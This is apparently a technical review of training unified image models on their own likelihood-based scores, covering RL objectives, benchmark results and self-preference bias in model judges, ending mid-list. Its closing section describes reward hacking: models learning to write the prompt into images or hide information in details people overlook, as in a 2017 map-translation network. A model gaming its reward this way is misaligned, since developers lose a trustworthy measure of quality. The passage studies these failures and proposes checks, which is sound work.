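J = (1/G) · Σ min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − κ · KL(π, π₀), summed over i = 1 … G.

- G is the number of candidates in the group, and Aᵢ is the advantage of candidate i.
- ρᵢ is the probability of candidate i under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version of the model that generated it.
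- clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces ρᵢ with the nearest value in that range, where ε is a small number such as 0.2.
- KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model π₀.
- κ sets how much that movement costs.

At the first update, every ρᵢ is 1 and the advantages sum to zero, so the terms also sum to zero. Making images 1 and 3 more probable and images 2 and 4 less probable raises this sum. If image 1 becomes 10% more probable, its term rises from 1.31 to 1.44. With ε = 0.2, the term stops rising once the image is 20% more probable.

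For image 2, the term stops improving once the image is 20% less probable. But if the update makes image 2 more probable instead, taking the minimum keeps the full penalty, so training continues to correct the mistake.

Pan and colleagues use this objective and write the ratio for the whole generation of an image. Taken literally, this ratio would be hard to use with long sequences. If each of 576 tokens became 0.1% more probable, the whole image would become 78% more probable, far outside the clipping range. Implementations for language models commonly compute a ratio for each token instead and give every token the advantage of the whole output.

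Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the differences between nearly identical candidates. If the four rewards were −0.700, −0.705, −0.7015 and −0.7035, they would be a hundredth as far apart as those in the table, but the advantages would be the same. The KL term and clipping limit the step size but don't prevent this scaling, so GRPO could also benefit from skipping groups with very close scores.

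### Updating a diffusion generator

Both objectives need the probability of the generated image. For Janus-Pro, this is the product of the image's token probabilities. The same is true for X-Omni, which predicts image tokens in order and uses a diffusion model only to turn them into pixels. Qu and colleagues note that DPO is easy to apply to models with discrete image tokens but less suitable for models with continuous features, whose generation probabilities are hard to obtain. For those models, they developed a version of DPO that uses a kernel (a measure of similarity between features).

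BAGEL's images have no token probabilities either. Huang and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods that deal with this in different ways.

The usual sampler for flow-matching models is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so its steps have no useful probabilities. FlowGRPO adds a little noise at each step, which gives the next state a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction. GRPO can then compute its probability ratio at each step.

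Suppose an image were a single number. At one step, the network predicted 0, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the sampler drew 0.3. If the updated network predicts 0.1, its prediction is closer to the sampled value, and the ratio for the step is 1.11. If the advantage is positive, training rewards this change.

AWM (Advantage Weighted Matching) replaces the log-likelihood with the network's error in denoising the finished image, the same substitution a diffusion model can make when it scores descriptions. It weights this error by the advantage, so training reduces the error on good images and increases it on bad ones.

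DiffusionNFT also adds noise to finished images, but it handles the bad ones differently. It compares the new network's prediction with the old one's and constructs a mirrored prediction, which differs from the old one in the opposite direction. Training fits the new prediction to good images and the mirrored prediction to bad ones, so the network moves away from the bad images without maximising an error.

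With BAGEL's own prompt likelihood as the reward, the results were:

| Method | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| FlowGRPO | 85.3 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| DiffusionNFT | 89.1 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| AWM | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

All three methods improved all three results, so the reward's benefit doesn't depend on one particular algorithm. FlowGRPO achieved most of AWM's gain on short TIIF prompts but less than a quarter of its gain on GenEval. DiffusionNFT and AWM may work better because they train on the same denoising error that the generator originally learned from. Each result comes from a single reported run, and DiffusionNFT and AWM differ by less than a point, which is too little to support a preference.

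DiffusionNFT also worked on two generators with an outside scorer. Z-Image rose from 81.9 to 91.0 on GenEval, and Qwen-Image rose from 87.9 to 90.5. The gains were larger on GenEval2, a newer and harder version, where Z-Image rose from 30.6 to 49.7 and Qwen-Image from 32.4 to 60.1.

For BAGEL, Huang and colleagues used 16 denoising steps per image and trained on six of them, chosen at random from the first ten. The early steps, when the image is noisiest, determine which objects appear and where, so training on them suits a reward that mostly measures content. Most of the improvement under AWM was in counting (74.1 to 84.4), position (71.0 to 81.5) and matching colours to objects (74.8 to 81.5).

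### Training Janus-Pro in both directions

Hong and colleagues' method, now called SUDER, is the main test of training on images and descriptions together. It raised Janus-Pro-7B's GenEval score from 0.79 to 0.84. Counting improved most (0.57 to 0.70), followed by matching colours to objects (0.64 to 0.71) and position (0.77 to 0.82).

The researchers also trained the model on each kind of output alone, using SimPO each time. The first three columns of results are from T2I-CompBench. HallusionBench tests whether a model's answers about an image contradict what the image shows.

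| Training | Colour | Shape | Texture | HallusionBench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.643 | 0.349 | 0.485 | 37.0 | 74.0 |
| Descriptions only | 0.531 | 0.336 | 0.414 | 38.9 | 81.4 |
| Images only | 0.782 | 0.579 | 0.727 | 37.3 | 77.3 |
| Both | 0.777 | 0.576 | 0.729 | 38.9 | 81.5 |

The model trained on both images and descriptions did about as well on each task as the models trained on only one. This is useful because joint training often makes one ability worse. Training on descriptions alone made image generation worse. Hong and colleagues call the loss slight, but the colour score fell by 0.11, or 17%. Training on images at the same time more than reversed this loss.

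In the other direction, training on images alone helped with understanding. It raised LLaVA-Bench by 3.3 points, almost half the gain from training on both images and descriptions. This may be because the prompts are a kind of description, and learning to draw them links words to visual features that the understanding branch also uses. But HallusionBench rose by only 0.3 points in the same run, so the benefit may be limited to open-ended questions like those in LLaVA-Bench.

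Joint training also produced uneven gains in understanding. LLaVA-Bench scores rose by 7.5 points and HallusionBench scores by 1.9. MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 79.6 to 80.1. POPE barely changed, while SEED-Bench, which tests general image understanding, and MMMU, which tests college-level subjects, stayed the same. The training evidently changed how the model writes about images more than what it can recognise. Some of the LLaVA-Bench gain could come from longer answers, which the image likelihood may favour.

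The headline results for T2I-CompBench don't come from a single model. The colour and shape scores (0.7824 and 0.5786) match the model trained only on images, while the texture score (0.7292) matches the model trained on both images and descriptions. That joint model scored 0.7773 on colour and 0.5763 on shape. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion, but the joint-training row is the better one for comparing methods. The tables with this discrepancy still use the method's old name, DSR (short for "dual self-reward"), so a revision under the new name may have corrected it.

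The other T2I-CompBench scores improved less. Spatial relations rose from 0.206 to 0.252, complex prompts from 0.351 to 0.386, and non-spatial relations, such as one person watching another, from 0.309 to 0.314. During training, image generation improved steadily, while the LLaVA-Bench score rose early and then levelled off. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the model's understanding already being strong at the start, which left less room to improve.

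### Two models that train each other

In another experiment, Hong and colleagues used two separate models, one to generate images and one to describe them. In each epoch (one pass through the training data) they froze one model and trained the other on the frozen model's scores, then swapped. Xia and colleagues used a similar scheme with two translation models in 2016.

The separate models did better than the unified one at each task. Hong and colleagues conclude that a better describer provides better rewards for the generator, and vice versa. Each model does well when the other can recover the original input from its output, so the two aren't opponents, even though Hong and colleagues call the training "adversarial".

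Another possible explanation is that a model with only one task avoids interference from the other. This effect appears small in the table above. Compared with joint training, training on images alone gained 0.005 on colour and 0.002 on shape, and lost 0.002 on texture. So if the separate generator was clearly ahead of the joint model, most of its lead probably had another cause.

The better scorer is a plausible source of the improvement, but freezing it may also help. In a unified model, every update to the generator can also change the scorer, so the training target shifts. With two models, the scorer stays the same for a whole epoch. To separate these effects, one could train a generator for equally long against a frozen copy of the original Janus-Pro, which would be stable but not get better.

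This approach requires a second full-size model in memory. It also produces two specialised models, which defeats the purpose if the developer wanted one model that does both tasks.

### X-Omni and the weaker generator

Pan and colleagues trained X-Omni only on images, using GRPO and their geometric-mean reward. They updated the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. X-Omni's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81, with the largest gains in matching attributes to objects (0.26 to 0.58) and in position (0.40 to 0.61). When a language model rewrote the test prompts first, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.84, a smaller gain, so rewriting had already fixed some of the errors that training corrected.

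The DPG-Bench score rose from 84.1 to 85.7. The larger gain on GenEval isn't surprising, because the training prompts focused on positions and quantities, which GenEval tests directly.

GenEval++ uses prompts with three or more objects and more complicated layouts, and GPT-4.1 judges the images. X-Omni's overall score rose from 0.282 to 0.404 after training, but one of the published numbers is probably wrong. For every other model in the comparison, the overall score is the average of seven category scores, but the trained X-Omni's category scores average 0.432. Either its overall score is too low or one of its category scores is too high. Lowering one category score by 0.2 would give the published overall score.

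The score fell in only one category, from 0.50 to 0.40 on prompts that test only counting, while it rose from 0.150 to 0.525 on prompts that combine counting with position. All the scores are multiples of 0.025, which fits 40 prompts per category. The decline therefore amounts to about four prompts and may be chance.

Training on images had little effect on understanding:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
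|---|---|---|
| POPE (whether objects are present) | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| GQA (reasoning about scenes) | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| MMBench (broad multiple choice) | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| SEED-Bench (general understanding) | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 712 | 709 |

Five of the six results fell slightly. Pan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that better generation improves fine-grained understanding, because five subtasks of another test, MMT-Bench, rose by 1.4 to 5.1 points. This is weak evidence, because the overall MMT-Bench score rose by only 0.16 points, so the remaining subtasks can't have improved much on average. The subtasks also seem to be small. Discipline knowledge rose from 38.46% to 42.31%, which matches going from 10 to 11 correct answers out of 26.

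Pan and colleagues also trained a weaker version of X-Omni, with about the same understanding (50.7 on MMT-Bench, against 49.8 for the regular version) but much worse generation. Its GenEval score rose by 138%, compared with 19% for the regular version. They take this as a sign that the method works better when the gap between understanding and generation is wider.

| Version of X-Omni | GenEval before | GenEval after | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
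|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 41% |
| Weak | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 37% |

The last column divides the gain by the distance to a perfect score, and on this measure the two versions did about equally well. The weak version had more than twice as much room to improve, and it still ended well below the regular version's starting score. The percentages exaggerate the difference further because they divide by a low starting score. The gap between scorer and generator may well matter, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of room to improve, since a weaker generator increases both. A better test would keep the generator the same and make the scorer worse, for example by blurring the images before scoring them.

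On GenEval++ prompts with several counts, the weak version's score rose from 0 to 0.175. Pan and colleagues say the reward transferred knowledge that the generator had lacked. It is more likely that the generator already got such prompts right occasionally, because GRPO can only make images more probable after the model has sampled them. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would still score zero about one time in eight when tested on one image for each of 40 prompts. The generator may also have learned to count from simpler prompts, which it got right more often, and then combined several counts in one picture.

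## How a model's judgement of its own work is biased

People use "self-bias" for several faults in a model's scores, and only some of them do much harm when the model ranks its own candidates.

| Fault | What the scorer does | Does it change the ranking within a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Scores everything too high | Rarely |
| Own-output preference | Scores its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models | Rarely |
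| Familiarity preference | Scores typical-looking outputs higher, whoever made them | Yes, if some candidates look more typical than others |
| Shared blind spot | Misses the same errors that the generator makes | Yes |

Leniency and familiarity preference can affect any scorer. Familiarity preference is easy to mistake for own-output preference, because a model's own output is usually more familiar to it than output from other sources.

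### What cancels within a group

All the candidates in a group come from the same model, so if the scorer adds the same bonus to everything it made, their ranking stays the same. A bias that affects some candidates more than others can still change the ranking.

Suppose a model generates four images for the prompt "six cats", and two scorers rate them. One scorer adds a point to each image because the model made it. The other adds no extra points but can't distinguish six cats from seven.

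| Image | Fair score | With a bonus for own work | From a scorer that can't count to seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cats, sharp | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Six cats, blurred | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Seven cats, sharp | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Seven cats, blurred | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The bonus raises the group's mean from 5.5 to 6.5, so the advantages don't change. With the scorer that can't count, the sharp picture of seven cats gets an advantage of +1 and the blurred picture of six gets −1. The model then learns to draw sharper pictures, whether or not they show the right number of cats.

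Bhatnagar (2026) found in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* that two automatic judges of generated images counted accurately up to five objects, but not six or seven.

A constant bonus also fails to cancel out when scores reach the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, a one-point bonus would turn scores of 3, 4 and 5 into 4, 5 and 5, so the best two images would tie. A constant bonus also affects which images pass a fixed threshold. Han and colleagues dropped every group whose best image scored below 7 out of 10, and a one-point bonus would let in groups whose best image deserved only a 6. If a developer adds real photographs or another model's images to the group, a bonus for the model's own work changes the ranking.

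### Measuring a preference for one's own outputs

If a model gives its own images high scores, they may simply be good, or the model may be a lenient judge. Separating these explanations takes at least two models that score both their own images and each other's. Suppose models A and B give these average scores:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| A's images | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| B's images | 7.0 | 7.2 |
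| A's lead | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Both judges score A's images higher, but A's lead is 0.8 points larger when A is the judge. Leniency doesn't affect this 0.8-point gap, because each lead is the difference between two scores from the same judge. Image quality doesn't affect it either, because both judges score the same images.

The excess combines two preferences, A's for A's images and B's for B's. Each could be 0.4, or A's could be 0.8 and B's zero. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, fits a model that gives the average of the two and extends to any number of models:

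score = overall level + generator's effect + judge's effect + γ (only when the judge made the output).

In a full table, γ is the average of the scores that judges give their own outputs minus the average of all the other scores. Here that is 7.6 − 7.2 = 0.4, which is half the excess.

The calculation assumes that both judges use the scale in the same way. If B's scores all fall in a narrow range, they will show only a small lead for A, even if B has no preference for its own images. We can't rule this out with only two models, but with more, a developer can divide each judge's scores by their standard deviation or compare ranks.

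Even then, we can't tell from the excess why a judge scores its own work higher. Judge A may give higher scores to glossy images and also produce them, or it may miss mistakes that it also makes when generating images. Testing the judge on glossy images from a third model would help check for a bias towards gloss, and human labels would help find the mistakes it misses.

A ranking by a single judge can't show whether that judge favours models from its own family. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models depict abstract concepts, a judge from the Qwen family ranked two Qwen image generators third and fifth out of six. The paper notes that this shows no simple family advantage but doesn't rule out bias. An unbiased judge might have ranked the two generators fourth and sixth.

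### Twelve multimodal judges

The most detailed study of multimodal models judging their own work appeared in April 2026. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions and then score one another's:

1. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, for a total of 54,000 captions.
2. Every model scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without. This gave about 1.3 million scores.
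3. The researchers averaged the scores for each combination of judge and caption writer.
4. They standardised each judge's averages across the 12 writers, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes leniency and differences in how widely judges spread their scores.
5. They then standardised the results for each writer across the 12 judges, which removes differences in caption quality.

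When a model judges its own captions, the remaining value is called its philautia score, after the Greek word for self-love. A score of 0 means the model rated its captions as the average judge did, and a score of 1 means it rated them one standard deviation higher.

| Model | With reference captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
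| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | above 0 | 1.26 |

All 12 models favoured their own captions in both settings. If none had this preference, each score would be about as likely to be negative as positive, and all 12 would be positive in only about one in 4,000 experiments.

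The size of a score is harder to interpret. With 12 judges, this kind of standardisation can't give a value above √11, or about 3.3. InternVL's score of 3.0 is close to that limit, which means that it was almost alone in rating its own captions highly. The score doesn't measure how many points higher its ratings were.

One unusual judge can also distort another model's score. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions such a low rating (−3.25) that it widened the spread of ratings for those captions and shrank Qwen's own score. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's score with references rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

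Some of a model's preference for its own captions may come from misreading the photograph in the same way when it writes and when it judges, rather than from favouring its own writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a pile of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It then gave this caption 100 out of 100, compared with an average of 76 for its own captions. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their own averages. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave its caption 94.

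If such mistakes were the whole explanation, reference captions should have helped, because they describe what is in the picture. But only four of the 11 models with both scores in the table had clearly lower scores with references, while six had higher ones. This comparison isn't conclusive, since each score is relative to the other judges, which may have benefited even more from the references.

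Koyama and colleagues also found preferences between related models. Four of the 12 models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) use a language model from the Qwen family. Nine of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive, the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector (the part that links the image encoder to the language model) and some of its training data, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on captions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model.

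Shared parts and data are a plausible reason why some models favour each other, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other without any known connection. Koyama and colleagues note that they can't identify the cause when companies don't disclose their training data.

Combining the scores of five judges reduced the bias. The combined judge's preferences for the 12 writers ranged from −0.90 to 0.67, and each was smaller in absolute value than that writer's preference for itself. However, running five judges loses much of the simplicity that makes self-rewarding attractive.

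The study concerns captions and verdict scores. It doesn't test models judging images they generated or use the likelihood of an image as a score. Each model wrote only one caption per photograph, so the results show that models favour their own captions over other models' captions, but not whether they would rank several of their own correctly, which self-rewarding depends on.

### Evidence from text

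Studies of text judges disagree about how common it is for a model to prefer its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Physicians have not yet finished checking the rankings, but this comparison doesn't depend on knowing which answers are best.

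The same study shows that simpler measures of bias can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but it scored all answers strictly and ranked its own 2.2 places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but this was mostly justified, since the judges as a group also ranked it first.

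The preference also varied with length. A model's preference for its own answer fell by 0.54 places when that answer was twice as long as usual. In simulated consultations, though, the preference rose by 0.24 to 0.33 places when conversations were longer. Some of the fall may have come from longer answers already ranking near the top, where there is less room to move up. Still, a bonus that depends on length wouldn't fully cancel among a model's own candidates.

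Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found no general tendency among 20 models to favour their own answers. They compared answers that two other models had rated as about equally good, and counted how often a judge chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown. They then subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between other models' answers. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

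The baseline corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. It doesn't seem to correct for a judge's stylistic preferences, though Yang and colleagues claim that it does. Each outside answer is the target as often as it is the alternative, so a preference for bullet points would average out of the baseline. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them would still appear to favour its own answers.

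Familiarity may explain some of the positive results. According to Żatuchin's review, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict. Koyama and colleagues suggest the same mechanism for captions but didn't test it.

Żatuchin's own analysis, from October 2026, also points to shared taste. It uses an earlier experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could miss a self-preference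 below about four points, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

The type of task might explain some of the disagreement. The product descriptions all used the same facts, so the judges were mostly comparing style. An answer to a medical question contains claims that the judge may have to check against what it learned in training, and a model that learned something false will probably accept the same error when judging that it made when answering.

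Results from tasks with checkable answers fit this explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges wrongly passed outputs that had failed an automatic check. To control for leniency, it compared how often each judge passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as theirs. The ratio exaggerates the practical effect, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of all its verdicts and presumably passed very few of the other models' failures. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most judges' ratios were between 1.0 and 1.3. A programmer who misunderstands a problem will often approve a solution based on the same misunderstanding, and models may do something similar.

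### Blind spots that both branches share

To look for shared blind spots in a unified model, a developer can compare the scorer's errors with the generator's:

1. Generate several images for prompts in different categories, such as colour, counting and lettering.
2. Have people mark each image as right or wrong.
3. For each category, calculate the share of images that are wrong. This is the generator's error rate.
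4. Pair right and wrong images for the same prompt, and calculate how often the scorer prefers the wrong one.
5. Repeat the fourth step with an outside scorer.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Category | Wrong images | Pairs the model's own scorer gets wrong | Pairs the outside scorer gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 15% | 8% | 10% |
| Counting | 40% | 45% | 18% |
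| Lettering | 60% | 31% | 32% |

The generator often makes counting errors, and the model's own scorer does little better than chance at judging them, although the outside scorer can detect them. Lettering has more wrong images than counting, but it is about equally hard for both scorers, so the difficulty isn't specific to this model. A developer could keep the self-reward for colour and use an outside scorer for counting prompts.

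This test misses anything the generator never gets right, because there are no correct images to pair with the wrong ones. Real photographs or another model's images can serve as the correct images. An error rate well above 50% would be worse than one near 50%, because the scorer would consistently score the wrong images higher.

There appear to be no published tests of this kind for a unified model scoring its own images, and no studies that use human-labelled images to compare how strongly the model and outside judges prefer the model's own outputs. The closest evidence on scoring comes from Jin and colleagues, who found that BAGEL's scores agreed better with an outside evaluator than another scorer's did. This suggests that BAGEL's blind spots aren't severe, but the result doesn't break the errors down by category.

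*UmniBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had unified models answer questions about their own images, with correct answers derived from the prompts. The share of correct answers correlated at about 0.8 with people's ratings of the images. But this correlation was across test cases, so much of it could come from some cases being easier than others, and it doesn't show that a model can rank several images for the same prompt. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have drawn the image badly or misread a good one.

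A benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides indirect evidence. It has models answer the same questions in words and in pictures. They report how often BAGEL was right in each form and how often it was right in both. From these figures, we can calculate whether BAGEL was more likely to get a question wrong in words if it also got it wrong in pictures.

| Type of question | Wrong in words when the picture was right | Wrong in words when the picture was wrong |
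|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 11% | 13% |
| Instruction following | 39% | 47% |
| Numbers | 71% | 84% |
| Reasoning | 54% | 65% |

The errors overlap slightly in every category. Some questions are harder than others, which would produce an overlap even between unrelated models. The estimates for numbers and reasoning are uncertain, because BAGEL drew the right picture for only 8% of the number questions and 5% of the reasoning questions.

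The high error rates for numbers may matter more than the overlap. In these questions, the model sees two kinds of object and has to swap their quantities, which is harder than counting alone. BAGEL answered 17% of them correctly in words, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B only 26%, so an outside scorer might not help much with numbers. But counting was among the abilities that improved most when BAGEL and Janus-Pro trained on their own scores, so their scorers must detect at least some counting errors.

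Many unified models use separate encoders for understanding and generation (*What Generation Knows*, 2026), which probably limits the overlap.

An outside scorer can also miss the same mistakes as the model it checks. Bhatnagar used InternVL3.5-8B to choose the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then compared its choices with single images from a version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning. People judged InternVL's choices correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the single images. Judgements by Qwen3-VL-8B, a second vision-language model, showed no difference because it accepted more of InternVL's mistakes. The two vision-language models come from different families, although both contain a Qwen3 language model.

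*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that unified models built on the same base model behave much more alike than models that share only a similar architecture. When choosing an outside scorer to catch a model's blind spots, it's therefore worth checking both who released the scorer and which base model it uses.

### Is a likelihood less biased than a verdict?

Scoring by prompt likelihood avoids some of these problems because the model doesn't give an opinion. It doesn't rate its work on a scale, where a lenient judge could bunch its scores at the top, or answer a yes-or-no question, where it might say "yes" too readily. It also doesn't compare its work with a competitor's, the format in which Pombal and colleagues found the strongest self-preference.

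Likelihood scoring is also less affected by the model's preference for familiar text, since every candidate image is scored on the same prompt. When the score is the likelihood of the image, the description is only the input, so its predictability doesn't directly affect the score.

Likelihood scores are still affected by the model's blind spots, because these arise before the model produces any score. If the understanding branch can't distinguish a picture of six cats from one of seven, it will give the word "six" the same probability for both, just as it would give the same answer if asked how many cats each one shows.

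Shared training data can cause the same problem even when the branches have separate encoders and weights. Suppose many captions in the data call llamas "alpacas". The generator will then sometimes draw a llama when the prompt asks for an alpaca. The understanding branch learned from the same captions, so it might give "alpaca" a probability of 0.6 for a picture of an alpaca and 0.5 for a picture of a llama. The two log-likelihoods differ by only 0.18 nats, and a small change in the lighting or background could outweigh that difference.

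The same captions would affect how the model scores its descriptions. If it describes a photograph of a llama as "an alpaca in a field", the generation branch should give the photograph a lower probability than it would with the correct word. The two probabilities would be close, however, because the branch has learned that "alpaca" often means a llama. The wrong description would therefore score nearly as well as the correct one. Asking the model "Is this an alpaca?" wouldn't help, because the answer would depend on the same captions.

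How familiar an image looks could also affect the prompt likelihood in practice, because real models aren't perfectly consistent. If BAGEL usually draws crowds in a certain way, its understanding branch may give the word "crowd" a higher probability for such a picture than for an equally accurate one in another style. The extra image features that BAGEL's scorer takes from its generator improve the scorer overall, but they might strengthen this effect.

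If BAGEL and OmniGen2 each scored both models' images, the calculation with judges A and B would measure this effect without any training. The comparison would have to use only images that people had marked as correct, and the scores would need a common scale. Adding verdicts on the same images would make it possible to compare the two kinds of score directly.

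## What goes wrong when the self-reward is optimised

A scorer can rank a model's ordinary images well and still be a bad target for training. At first, poor images with high scores may be too rare to matter. But training makes high-scoring images more common whether or not they are good, so these errors can become frequent. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

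Suppose a model draws "two cats asleep outdoors" correctly half the time and otherwise almost always draws five cats. One image in a thousand instead shows a sign with the prompt written on it. The sign makes the prompt very easy to predict, so it scores −0.05, compared with −0.45 for a correct picture and −0.95 for five cats. Training maximises the average score minus κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the drift penalty that GRPO uses. The best model under this objective makes each image y with a probability proportional to

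π₀(y) · exp(S(y)/κ),

where π₀(y) is the image's probability under the starting model and S(y) is its score. A smaller κ lets the model move further from its starting point.

| | Two cats | Five cats | Sign | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | −0.70 |
| κ = 0.2 | 91.2% | 7.5% | 1.3% | −0.48 |
| κ = 0.1 | 89.6% | 0.6% | 9.8% | −0.41 |
| κ = 0.05 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 85.6% | −0.11 |

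At first, training does what the developer wants. With a weaker penalty, the model replaces correct pictures with pictures of signs. The average score improves with each row of the table, so the developer can't tell from the reward curve alone when to stop training.

Training can reinforce drawing the sign only if the model sometimes draws one. If it did so once in every thousand images, a run the size of Huang and colleagues', with about 195,000 images, would include about 195 examples.

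There are at least five ways a likelihood self-reward could go wrong:

| Failure | What a person might notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Images that are easy to read back but don't depict the prompt | Unrequested lettering | Predicted |
| Information in details people overlook | Scores that fall after slight blurring | Seen in older reconstruction networks, predicted here |
| Loss of variety | Similar images for the same prompt | Seen with other rewards, predicted here |
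| Neglect of qualities the prompt doesn't mention | Extra limbs, warped objects | Seen with other rewards, predicted here |
| A scorer that shifts during training | Changing scores for the same saved images | Indirect signs with likelihood self-rewards |

### Images that are easy to read back

A model could make a prompt easy to recover from an image by depicting it faithfully, but it could also add a caption along the bottom edge or a jumper with "CAT" across the front.

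The rewards that Pan and colleagues report are some evidence against wholesale cheating of this kind. The geometric-mean reward for the weak version of X-Omni rose from 0.018 to 0.038. If the model had learned to write its prompts legibly in its images, the reward should have been much higher, because most words after the first few would be nearly certain. A generator that is better at lettering would learn to do this more easily.

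One remedy is to run text-recognition software on each image and blur any words that the prompt didn't request before scoring. This adds another model to the training loop, and it could blur a road sign that belongs in a street scene. Penalising all lettering would be simpler, but the model would then get worse at generating posters and shop fronts.

### Details that people overlook

In 2017, researchers found that a pair of networks trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again could reconstruct details that the maps didn't appear to show. The first network had stored these details in the map as a faint pattern that the second could decode, which let the pair pass a test of how well they reconstructed the photographs.

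Such a hidden code is less likely with self-rewards. The 2017 networks learned from gradients that passed through both of them, so training could adjust a faint pattern directly. In self-rewarding, the generator learns only from the scores of images it has sampled, which makes a code much harder to discover. A frozen scorer also can't learn to read a new code.

The risk is greater if the scorer takes the generator's image tokens directly. Pan and colleagues' equations condition the prompt on these tokens, which a separate diffusion decoder turns into pixels. If their implementation does the same, the scorer never processes the finished picture. The tokens could then carry information that the pixels don't show, and the score would miss errors that the decoder introduces.

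Descriptions could also carry a code. A model trained in both directions might learn to write "kitty" for a cat on the left and "feline" for one on the right. This would help the generation branch predict the original image, but a reader would learn nothing about the cat's position. Testing the descriptions with another image generator could reveal the code, because that generator wouldn't benefit from these word choices.

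A developer can slightly blur, resize or compress each image before scoring it. If this lowers the scores much more than it did before training, the model may be relying on details that people don't notice. Making these changes at random throughout training would remove much of the incentive to rely on such details, though it would also make small objects harder to score.

### Less variety and more distortion

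A self-reward scores each image on its own, so it does not favour variety among images for the same prompt. Suppose ginger cats score −0.40 and equally faithful tabby cats score −0.45, and the model starts by drawing both equally often. The formula above then gives 73% ginger cats at κ = 0.05 and more than 99% at κ = 0.01.

The prompt likelihood may also be higher for plain pictures. A garden with a fence, a bird bath and a bicycle gives the scorer more to describe, so it could assign "two cats asleep outdoors" a lower probability than if the same cats were on an empty lawn.

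Other rewards already have this effect. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro-1B for about 3,000 steps. (They are a different team from the Hong and colleagues who developed SUDER.) They used four rewards:

- HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer
- an object detector
- a vision-language model fine-tuned to check images against prompts
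- HPS and the object detector together

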